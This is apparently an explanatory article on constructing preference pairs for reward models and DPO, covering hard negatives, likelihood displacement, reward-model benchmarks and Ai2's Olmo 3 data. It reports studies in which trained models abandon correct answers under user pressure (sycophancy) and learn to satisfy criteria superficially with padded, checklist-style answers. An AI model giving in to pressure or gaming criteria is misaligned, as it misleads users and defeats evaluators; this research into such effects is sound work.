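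Jin and colleagues also had GPT-4o write criteria for existing pairs, but a criterion could favour either answer, so the same pair could have different winners under different criteria. Three other models checked that each label followed from its criterion. The team trained one reward model on ordinary pairs alone and another on those pairs plus about 69,000 with criteria. On the text part of their test, the first model's accuracy fell from 74.0% before training to 62.3%, while the second model reached 85.8%. Every test item includes a criterion, so a model trained on criteria has an obvious advantage. Still, the result shows that a reward model trained only on bare labels can learn a fixed preference that stops it from following a stated criterion.

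Judge models also have fixed preferences. Jin's team had models choose between answers first without a criterion and then with one. When the criterion favoured the answer the model hadn't chosen, accuracy was lower by an average of 26% for GPT-4o mini and 18.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, and newer judges may follow instructions more closely. The test is easy to repeat on any judge. Average accuracy won't reveal the problem, because a judge that ignores the rubric is still right whenever the rubric matches its preference.

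Judges in the same study were also more accurate when they compared two answers side by side than when they scored each one separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.6% of the time with side-by-side comparison and 53.3% with separate scoring, and the gaps for the other five models were similar or larger. Broad scores are often equal, which may explain part of the gap. Similarly, NVIDIA's annotators rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other because this helped them keep their scores consistent.

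A model in training can also learn to satisfy criteria superficially. Hitzig and colleagues warn that using CoVal scores as a training target could encourage long, checklist-style answers and amplify participants' biases. They recommend using the scores mainly for diagnosis and controlled experiments. The risk of checklist-style answers is greatest when most criteria reward adding something, as in the full rubric for basic income. A criterion that answers be no longer than the question requires would help, as would pairs in which the rejected answer mentions everything on the list but gets an important point wrong.

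## Writing plausible wrong answers: edited and generated negatives

Developers can write hard negatives from a rubric, as OpenAI did when it generated refusals with specific faults chosen using its safety policy. Ideally, each hard negative fails one criterion and is otherwise about as good as the right answer.

Suppose a user deposits 1,000 at 5% compound interest and asks how much the account will hold after two years. The right answer is 1,102.50. Simple interest pays 5% of the original deposit every year, so anyone who uses it by mistake gets 1,100:

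| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 5% of 1,000 is 50 | 5% of 1,000 is 50 |
| Second year | 5% of 1,050 is 52.50 | 5% of 1,000 is 50 |
| Total | 1,102.50 | 1,100 |

A person can write this kind of pair in four steps:

1. Pick one criterion to break. Here it is that the answer must use the kind of interest the user asked about.
2. Change only what depends on that criterion. The second year's interest drops to 50 and the total to 1,100. The addition stays correct, because a slip there would break a second criterion.
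3. Match the length, format and tone of the right answer. Both versions have three lines and sound equally sure.
4. Show both answers, in random order, to someone who can't see the label. Ask which one is worse and whether they differ in anything else. Keep the pair only if this person picks the intended answer for the intended reason.

The same steps work for a false claim in a factual answer or a call to the wrong tool. Writing pairs by hand is slow, so researchers have automated most of the work. Some edit existing answers, some train a model to produce wrong ones, and others choose errors from a planned list.

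### Editing an existing answer

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, started from the worse answer. In their method, CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered a prompt and a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, improved the answer with small revisions. The revision became the chosen answer and the original became the rejected one. If Llama answered the interest question with 1,100, GPT-4 Turbo would correct the second year and the total and leave the first line alone. Nobody has to invent a mistake, because the rejected answer contains one that the model in training made.

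To test the method, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built several datasets from the same 32,000 prompts and trained the Llama model on each. In one, GPT-4 Turbo picked the better of two Llama answers. In another, it wrote a new answer from scratch, which always counted as better than Llama's. They trained with both DPO and their own loss, APO-zero, and measured the gain on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. APO-zero separately pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, whereas DPO only widens the gap between them.

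| GPT-4 Turbo's role | Word overlap within pairs | Best gain with DPO | Best gain with APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revises Llama's answer (CLAIR) | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Picks between two Llama answers | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Writes a new answer | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 |

The chosen answers in the first and last rows come from the same strong model, yet revising worked far better than rewriting. A new answer differs from Llama's in many ways unrelated to quality, and the model learns those too. The evidence for revising over picking is weaker. Picking did better with plain DPO, and CLAIR's lead with APO-zero shrank from 3 points to 0.6 on a later version of the benchmark. Each figure is the best of 18 checkpoints saved during training, so all of them are somewhat inflated.

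The revisions were larger than the method's description suggests. In one published example, GPT-4 Turbo corrected a count of Paris restaurants from two to three but also added a remark about the city's status as a culinary capital, so the pair rewards padding as well as correct counting.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, instead added errors to correct answers. They found that about 75% of the errors made by Qwen2-7B, a small open model, were slips inside an otherwise sensible step, such as a miscalculation, a wrong substitution or a forgotten term. So they prompted the model to put similar slips into its own correct solutions, one step at a time, by replacing, swapping or deleting about ten tokens. They discarded edits that changed too much of the text.

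They then trained the model to prefer the correct version of a step to the damaged one, given the correct steps before it. For the interest question, the model would be given the first year's line and learn to continue with "5% of 1,050" instead of "5% of 1,000". This puts the whole training signal on the step that contains the error. For each problem, they also included one ordinary pair of complete solutions, one right and one wrong.

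The smaller Qwen model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 52.2% to 59.9%. A 72-billion-parameter version gained only one point, and it solved 4 of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, both before and after training. Xu and colleagues think subtle slips weren't why it failed the AIME problems. Negatives are useful only if they resemble mistakes the model is likely to make. The interest pair would be trivial for the best models of 2026, so their developers need harder errors.

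Editing a good answer to make it worse is also more reliable in maths than elsewhere, because changing almost any number makes a solution wrong, while deleting ten tokens from an essay might improve it.

### Training a model to be wrong

The second approach is to train a separate model whose job is to produce convincing mistakes. Good models tend to reason their way to the right answer, and a wrong answer that comes from broken reasoning is easy to spot. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, dealt with this by running RL on maths problems with the usual reward turned around. They trained a Qwen2.5-7B model with this reward for each answer $y$:

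$$R(y)=\begin{cases}1+\lambda_r\,q(y)+\lambda_c\,s(y) & \text{well formed, wrong result}\\ \lambda_c\,s(y) & \text{well formed, right result}\\ -1 & \text{badly formed}\end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is a reward model's score for the solution, scaled from 0 to 1. A judge model scores the reasoning from 0 to 1 on whether it is relevant, supports its conclusion, follows instructions and is easy to read, which gives $s$. The constants $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_c$ set the weight of each score.

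With both constants at 0.5 and invented scores, the interest question might work out like this:

| Answer | $q$ | $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100, from tidy simple-interest working | 0.8 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 5,000, from multiplying 1,000 by 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,102.50, from correct working | not used | 1 | 0.5 |
| No final answer | not used | not used | −1 |

Without the penalty in the last row, the generator could produce a response that counts as wrong just by leaving out the final answer or garbling its format.

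Di and colleagues built each pair from a correct solution by the model they wanted to improve and a wrong one from the generator. They then ran DPO on three models that had already been trained with RL. For comparison, they also used ordinary wrong samples as the rejected answers. The table gives average scores over seven tests, five of them in maths.

| Model | RL only | RL, then DPO with ordinary wrong samples | RL, then DPO with generated negatives |
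|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

Generated negatives beat RL alone by only 0.24 to 0.55 points, far less than the average improvement of 2.03% in the paper's abstract. The 7B model's largest gain on a maths test, from 11.0% to 14.7% on the 2024 AIME, is about one more problem out of 30. Generated negatives had a larger advantage over ordinary wrong samples, which left all three models worse off than no DPO.

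A model classified the errors in the ordinary negative samples as mostly faulty logic, and those in the generated negatives as mostly wrong facts, theorems or definitions. The reward model scored the generated negatives nearly as high as correct solutions. This was partly guaranteed because the generator had been trained to raise that same model's scores, so the high scores are weak evidence that a person would find the mistakes convincing.

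### Choosing errors from a list

A generator produces whichever mistakes earn the most reward, and these may not be the ones a developer cares about. A list of planned errors gives more control. Yang, Li and Wang (2026), in *DIARC*, used one for ARC puzzles, in which a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. They planned errors at three levels, which have rough equivalents for the interest question:

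| Level | Change to the puzzle | Equivalent for the interest question |
|---|---|---|
| Finished output | Shift, thin out or add noise to the correct grid, using 28 ready-made changes | Swap two digits of the total: 1,120.50 |
| Common rule | Reverse an operation that many puzzle solutions share | Pay interest on the deposit instead of the balance: 1,100 |
| Rule of one task | Have GPT-5.4 rewrite this puzzle's rule into a close alternative | Treat 5% as the interest for both years together: 1,050 |

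Errors at the first level are easy to add, even for a developer who doesn't know the rule. But 1,120.50 doesn't follow from the working above it, so a model can reject it by checking the sum. At the other two levels, the whole answer follows from a wrong rule, so the model has to identify which rule applies.

The gains over SFT alone were mostly small. A model based on Qwen3-4B went from 96.3% to 97.0% on the original ARC benchmark and from 30.8% to 33.1% on its harder successor, a gain of about three of the 120 puzzles. Most of the headline scores come from whichever kind of negative did best on that test, so they slightly overstate what a developer could expect. On the harder benchmark, three of the four families of grid change slightly lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter model, so it is worth testing each type of error before using it at scale.

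Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, designed their negatives so that length would not reveal which answer was correct. Their models read two accounts of the same subject, such as two news reports, and listed the statements that agree, those that conflict, and those found in only one account. If every rejected list left something out, a model could learn to prefer longer lists. About half of the negatives replace correct items with wrong ones, which keeps the number of items about the same. The rest omit or add items, usually no more than a quarter of the list, or one item if the list is short.

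The researchers used a weak Llama model's mistakes as wrong answers where they could and made the rest themselves, using material from the same two texts. For example, they could spoil a list of conflicts by adding two statements that agree about the same fact. Such a pair is harder to reject than a statement from an unrelated article.

The length control worked better for lists of agreements than for lists of conflicts. For agreements, Hossain and Karmaker aimed for 25% omissions and 25% additions, which balance out. For conflicts, they aimed for 15% omissions and 40% additions, so always choosing the shorter list would be right about 62.5% of the time (40% plus half of the 45% that are replacements). That does not meet the coin-toss standard set by Curci and colleagues.

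All four models improved at finding agreements after DPO, but three got worse at finding conflicts. One of those three, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, fell from 22.7 to 18.6. SFT on the correct lists raised the same model to 50.8, but it used a learning rate 40 times higher, so the difference can't be attributed to the data alone. Hossain and Karmaker suspect that a single label on a whole list gives little guidance about the few items that differ. Pairing single steps, as Xu and colleagues did, avoids that problem.

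### When the negative isn't worse, or gives itself away

If the user had asked only about "5% interest for two years", without saying "compound", 1,100 could be right. If they had asked roughly how much they would have, 1,100 would be a good reply, and some people would prefer it to 1,102.50. Labeling 1,100 as the wrong answer would then train the model to avoid a good answer.

Di and colleagues tested the effect of removing the requirement that the generator's final answers be wrong, which meant some of the rejected answers could be correct. DPO with the full method had raised a Qwen model's average on five maths tests from 33.3 to 34.5. Without the requirement, the average fell to 27.0. In maths, an answer key can keep correct answers out of the rejected set, but open-ended tasks have to rely on the blind check in the fourth step.

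Edits can also leave patterns that mark the wrong answer. In the interest pair, the right answer contains decimals and the wrong one has only round numbers, so a model trained on thousands of similar pairs might learn that round totals are wrong. Varying the amounts helps, but adding mirrored pairs is a stronger fix. In these, the prompt asks for simple interest, so 1,100 is the chosen answer and 1,102.50 the rejected one, and the model has to use the prompt to tell which is right.

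Research on text embeddings supports this design. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar texts are. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested whether this similarity predicts which opinions a person would agree with. On real discussions, three widely used models picked the statement a person liked better 58% to 60% of the time. Blair and colleagues then had GPT-4o write statements that kept a person's wording but reversed their view, for instance by changing "legal" to "illegal", and others that kept the view but changed the wording. On these, the same models were right only 6% to 27% of the time because they had been relying on wording. This was hard to see in real discussions, where people who agree often use similar words. Training a model on examples where wording and opinion conflict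 also improved its predictions on the real discussions.

The model that writes or edits an answer can also leave traces. In CLAIR, GPT-4 Turbo edited every chosen answer, and in Di's pairs the generator wrote every rejected answer, so a model trained on these pairs could learn to recognise the style of GPT-4 Turbo or the generator. Developers can reduce the difference by having the editing model reword the other answer too, without changing its content. To check for remaining traces, they can train a small classifier to pick out the rejected answer without seeing the prompt. The classifier should do no better than chance on a set of mirrored pairs.

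### When the right answer becomes less likely

DPO sometimes lowers the probability of the chosen answer as well as the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that answers with the opposite meaning can gain the lost probability. They used DPO to train small models on a single prompt, after the models had learned to state in one word whether they agreed with a statement. When the chosen reply was "No" and the rejected reply was "Never", OLMo-1B's probability of replying "No" fell, on average, from 85% to a low of 1%, and "Yes" was among the replies that became more likely.

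The cause is how a language model represents words. It stores the text so far as a vector (a list of numbers) and has another vector for every token it could write next. The better a token's vector lines up with the text's vector, the higher the token's probability. A DPO step moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens' vectors are similar, they mostly cancel, and the remaining direction may line up best with a third token's vector.

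Suppose, as a simplification, that the vectors have only one number, for how strongly a reply expresses agreement. "Yes" is at 2, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. The step has size −1 − (−2) = 1, towards agreement. Each reply's score changes by its own position times the step, and its probability is in proportion to $e$ raised to its score:

| Reply | Position | Probability before | Probability after |
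|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 10% | 71% |
| No (chosen) | −1 | 80% | 28% |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 10% | 1% |

The DPO loss has gone down because "No" went from 8 times as likely as "Never" to about 22 times as likely, but the model now usually outputs "Yes".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts the effect. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the chosen answer, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score, called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity), is

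$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

where the first term measures how well the two sums line up and the second is the squared length of $H_c$. The researchers ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained models on groups from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more its chosen answers lost probability, and in the lowest group they gained. The number of characters that differed between the answers did not predict the effect. This doesn't clear edited negatives, however, since few UltraFeedback pairs are anywhere near as alike as the two interest answers.

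The most worrying result came from safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to increase refusals of unsafe requests in two models that already refused most of them, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt, and the preference data ranked refusals above answers that complied. For more than 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals, so a reward model chose the preferred one. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on new prompts. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another had made refusals in general less likely. The data didn't reward helpfulness, so the drop wasn't a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

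Many of those refusals were about equally good, whereas a proper hard negative breaks a criterion. But CHES depends on how similar the model's internal representations of the answers are, so a real error in the rejected answer doesn't remove the risk. OpenAI's pairs of a clean refusal and an insulting one also set one refusal against another, like the pairs that caused the trouble here. OpenAI used them only to fit a reward, and a developer who wanted to run DPO on them should watch the refusal rate. The risk also exists in maths. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that few answers there are correct, so probability lost by the right one can easily go to a wrong one.

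### Keeping the right answer likely

One remedy is to filter the data. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the models' refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the rates fell again when they kept more. This filtering discards at least 85% of the pairs, quite possibly including many of the hard ones that a developer worked to create.

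Other remedies change the loss, commonly by adding an SFT term for the chosen answer. In Razin's experiment, this prevented the drop in refusals but raised them less than filtering did. Xu and colleagues expected their near-identical pairs to cause displacement, so they applied the term only when the chosen answer had become less likely than at the start. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* uses only SFT on the chosen answer when the two ratings are less than half a point apart. For an edited negative, that would discard the rejected answer, which shows the mistake.

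*Rethinking DPO* traces the problem to the logarithm in the loss, which keeps falling without limit as a probability approaches zero. DPO can therefore go on reducing its loss just by making the rejected answer rarer. The paper's alternative, Bounded-DPO, replaces the model's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)$$

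The reference model's share never changes, so with $\lambda$ at 0.5 the mixture can't fall below half its starting value. With $\beta$ at 0.1, reducing the rejected answer's probability to zero adds only $0.1 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.07, to the margin. Any further increase has to come from making the chosen answer more likely.

This also puts a lower bound on the chosen answer's probability. The margin starts at zero and stays above zero as long as the loss keeps falling. The chosen answer's probability then can't fall by a larger proportion than the mixture's can, so it stays at or above half its original value. The proof assumes training on a single pair, so the bound may not hold exactly when the same model is trained on thousands of pairs.

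The researchers compared Bounded-DPO with plain DPO, with DPO plus an SFT term, and with DPOP, which adds a penalty whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was at the start:

| Loss | Following instructions, 0.5B model | Following instructions, 7B model | School maths, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
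| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO came first each time, but it beat the runner-up by about one point or less, and the researchers trained each model only once. They also used ordinary preference datasets, so its value for near-identical pairs is still a reasonable guess. Work on the loss continues, for example in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026). With any loss, developers can easily record the chosen answers' probabilities during training and sample new answers if those probabilities start to fall.

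### Hard pairs as tests

A pair that is difficult to learn from can also show whether a reward model judges substance or style. LLMBar, a 2023 benchmark, pairs an answer that follows the user's instruction with one that doesn't but may look better. RewardBench includes LLMBar pairs in its Chat-Hard category, where reward models trained on HelpSteer2 did much better than those trained on earlier datasets.

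RM-Bench varies the style systematically. As *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes, it has 1,327 prompts, each with three chosen and three rejected answers that differ in length and formatting. Comparing every chosen answer with every rejected one gives nine comparisons. The easy ones give the right answer the more elaborate style, the normal ones match the styles, and the hard ones give the wrong answer the advantage. For the interest question, a hard comparison would set a plain "1,102.50" against a page of headings and bullet points that arrives at 1,100. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists scores for many reward models, including these:

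| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

The first model does worse than chance on the hard comparisons, so style often outweighs correctness in its scores. A newer model with about a fortieth of its parameters does better. A developer who looked only at the easy column would think the three models were nearly equal.

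RewardBench 2 has 1,865 test items, and in most of them the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. This is stricter than comparing pairs, because a model that wins each comparison with a wrong answer 90% of the time, independently, beats all three only 73% of the time. Strong reward models now get most items right on both this benchmark and RM-Bench. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports RewardBench 2 scores of 84.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Llama and 85.0% for its own judging system, built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their RM-Bench averages were 92.8% and 91.5%, respectively.

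A reward model can score well on public tests and still miss the errors a particular product is prone to. A developer with a list of planned error types can keep some of them out of training and use them only for testing. If the reward model was trained on pairs whose wrong answer uses simple interest instead of compound, the developer can check whether it also rejects an answer that treats 5% as the total interest for both years.

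## Strong-model answers against weak-model answers: Ai2's Olmo 3

To write a hard negative, a developer has to choose a criterion, violate it, and check that nothing else changed. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, skipped these steps for many of the preference pairs used to train its Olmo 3 models. A large model wrote the chosen answers, and a much smaller one wrote the rejected answers. Ai2 labeled the answers only by which model wrote them, without using a rubric or having an annotator or judge model compare them.

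Researchers call this delta learning, after the difference in quality between the two answers. It is cheap, and it worked well for Ai2. But the model being trained also learns other differences between the models that wrote the answers, including some that nobody has managed to find in the pairs.

### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, began with a trait they could count. Llama-3.2-3B used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. They trained it on answers that had only two or three:

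| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the number of headings in the examples. DPO rewarded the step from two headings to three, and the model kept adding them until nearly every word was a heading. The last two rows show that DPO doesn't add headings by itself. This overshoot would be welcome if the trait were accuracy, but DPO can't distinguish the traits the developer wants more of from those they don't.

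The effect also appeared with general quality. Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback and removed the answers from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B or stronger. Training Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the remaining chosen answers lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, but using DPO on the same pairs instead raised it to 64.5. In another test, they trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's. This raised its average to 64.3, while reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. These gains are small, but no chosen answer in the second test was better than what the 8B model could already write.

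The main experiment used Tülu 3, an earlier open training recipe from Ai2. For its preference data, models with up to 72 billion parameters answered 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but took the chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Training on these pairs raised the starting model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while the original data raised it to 63.0. The 3B model that wrote the chosen answers averaged only 57.5. Even pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models, both far weaker than the starting model, raised its average to 59.3.

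Model size is a noisy label for which answer is better. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of the 3B and 1.5B pairs, but training on GPT-4o's labels instead of the size-based ones gave an average of 62.9, which was no improvement. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked size-based labels against answer keys. The keys distinguished between the two answers in only about a fifth of the pairs, mostly because both answers were wrong in the rest. Among the pairs they did distinguish, the larger model was right in 84.5% to 89.1% of those from agent tasks but only about 66% of those from reasoning tasks.

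In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that detailed criteria did not help a judge model either. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label answers in several ways and trained the Tülu 3 student on each set of labels. Scoring each answer separately with a short prompt led to an average benchmark score of 43.45. Putting both answers in one prompt led to 41.47, and adding explanations and model-written guidelines for each task reduced this to 40.33. But the benchmarks measure general ability, so they wouldn't show the value of a criterion such as "don't list a US hotline for users abroad", which a larger model has no particular reason to satisfy more often.

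### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove that delta learning can work for a simple classifier. Each model is an arrow, and it is more accurate the closer it points to the true direction. Let $a_s$, $a_c$ and $a_r$ be the cosines of the angles between the true direction and the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher. Training pushes the student towards the chosen teacher and away from the rejected one. This turns the student towards the truth if

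$$(a_c-a_r)(1-a_s^2) > a_s\,n$$

where $n$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own errors. With a student at 0.8 and teachers at 0.5 and 0.3, the left side is $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$, so the student improves as long as $n$ is below 0.09. Both teachers are worse than the student, but the chosen one points closer to the truth than the rejected one, so subtracting one arrow from the other still leaves a push towards the truth.

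That push also contains the teachers' errors, which do harm mainly when they reinforce the student's own. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so they rarely reinforce each other and $n$ stays close to zero. But language models learn from overlapping text and often from each other's answers, so their errors may be less independent than the proof requires. The useful signal also shrinks as the student improves.

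It is less clear what language models learn from these pairs. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) took a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model's right and wrong answers to 3,500 maths problems and paired them in all four possible ways. DPO on each pairing raised an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron student's score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when wrong answers were chosen over right ones. Most of the gain therefore came from something other than the correctness of the final answer.

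### How Ai2 built Olmo 3's pairs

Ai2 published the Olmo 3 recipe in December 2025. For Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before it answers, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered a 7-billion-parameter development model's average from 70.3 to 64.5, even though Qwen3-32B itself scored 83.2. DPO on the pairs raised the development model's average from 70.3 to 72.9. Ai2 suspects that the model had already learned from better examples in its earlier SFT and had nothing left to gain by copying these. DPO also gave RL a better starting point. After RL, the model with DPO averaged 74.1 and the model without it 71.9, though Ai2 ran each evaluation only once.

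For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, Ai2 also wanted pairs chosen by a judge model. It updated its Olmo 2 method with newer models to write the answers and GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o as the judge. The new data was no better than the old. Ai2's explanation is that nearly all the models writing answers had become good, so the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed in quality.

Ai2 then made the rejected answers worse on purpose. It made sure that every set of answers included some from weak models, and it used the lowest-scoring answer in the set as the rejected one. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter development model, with the average taken over nine benchmarks:

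| Preference data | Average | Competition maths | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 51.9 | 65.5 | 83.2 |
| Olmo 2's pairs | 55.5 | 71.3 | 84.5 |
| Newer generators and judge | 55.4 | 72.2 | 80.8 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 | 71.6 | 81.9 |
| The same, with the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 72.6 | 82.3 |
| Size-based pairs only | 57.6 | 79.1 | 78.6 |
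| Size-based and judged pairs | 60.4 | 80.0 | 83.0 |

The size-based pairs were much better for maths, but they made the model worse at following instructions than it had been after SFT. The judged pairs harmed instruction following less, which is a good reason to combine the two. The combined average is a little misleading, though, because about 70% of its lead over size-based pairs alone comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. The average gain on the other eight benchmarks was about one point.

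The finished set has 125,000 pairs of each kind and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026). In the longer conversations, the two versions differ only in the last answer, so the label can refer only to that answer. Ai2 also found that more pairs can make a model worse. With size-based pairs, scores on a chat benchmark and on logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on competition maths were still rising. Ai2 therefore tuned the dataset size as well as the learning rate and the mix of prompts.

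In both kinds of pair, the chosen answer tended to be longer, because larger models write more and judge models tend to rate longer text higher. The chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the size-based pairs, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the judged pairs. For chat prompts and longer conversations, Ai2 kept only the pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

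The length filter lowered scores on maths benchmarks, where longer working helps, but Ai2's staff almost always preferred the more concise model. The concise model was also better after RL. Ai2 suspects this is because RL capped the 7B model's answers at 8,000 tokens, and a concise model can fit more reasoning within that limit. But the filter limits only the size of the length difference, not which answer is longer. If every chosen answer were 90 tokens longer than its rejected one, all the pairs would pass, and length would still predict every label.

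AMD later trained a model on Olmo 3 Think's pairs, and at first DPO made it less accurate. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to the model's design rather than the pairs. The model sends each token through a few of many subnetworks called experts, and a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly among them kept running during DPO. After DPO, 54% of tokens had a different main expert than after SFT. Turning the mechanism off reduced this to 5% and eliminated the loss of accuracy.

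### Sycophancy that no pair shows

Blank and colleagues tested how often Olmo 3 7B abandons a correct answer under pressure. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then replied with one of 11 challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that an expert disagrees. They counted how often it switched to a wrong answer:

| Preference data | Switches to a wrong answer |
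|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 12% |
| Full Olmo 3 Instruct set | 32% |
| Size-based pairs only | 35% |
| Size-based pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

The rate stayed about the same through RL. The judged pairs alone raised it less than half as much as the full set did. On the same test, Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen answers, gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

The pairs contain no examples of this behaviour. Only 11 conversations in the set include a factual correction from the user, and in most of those the user is asking for a missing fact, which both answers supply. A Claude model that read every pair found that 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user's stance. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim, it was the chosen answer just 10.6% of the time. An annotator checking these pairs against a rule on sycophancy would conclude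 that the labels mostly discourage it. In the GPT-4o update, by contrast, users' ratings directly rewarded agreeable answers.

A result from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps explain how a student can go beyond both generators. If $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ are the probabilities with which the chosen and rejected answers occur in the data, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

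$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\propto$ means that the right side still has to be rescaled to sum to one. What counts is the ratio between the generators, however rare the behaviour is in both. Suppose answers differ only in whether they contain a certain phrase, which the chosen generator uses 20% of the time, the rejected generator 10% and the student 20%. With $\beta$ at 1, the phrase gets a weight of $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$ and its absence gets $0.8 \times 0.8/0.9 = 0.71$, so the trained student uses it 36% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the figure is above 99%. Real training stops long before this optimum, but it moves in the same direction. If the labels are reversed and $\beta$ is 1, the student's rate falls to 10%.

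The ratio also predicted sycophancy. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on pairs from nine generators in three model families, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. But the formula describes answers that occur in the data, and the data contains no examples of giving in to pressure. Something in Qwen3-32B's ordinary answers must be connected with its tendency to give in, but the researchers don't identify it.

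The signal, whatever it is, is spread thinly over the dataset. The researchers used the student's internal activity to rank the pairs by how strongly they pushed towards sycophancy, then removed the top 60,000. This had little effect on the student, although in earlier work removing 30,000 pairs by the same method had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour. About 75,000 randomly chosen size-based pairs were enough to reach the full model's sycophancy rate. Six other preference-training methods produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, while SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase.

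The same thing happened with Tülu 3. Training on its original judged pairs slightly reduced sycophancy, but the rate of sycophancy more than doubled when Blank and colleagues replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. They recommend pairing generators with similar rates of sycophancy, most practically by having a judge select answers from a large pool. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because stronger models tend to be more sycophantic and also win more comparisons.

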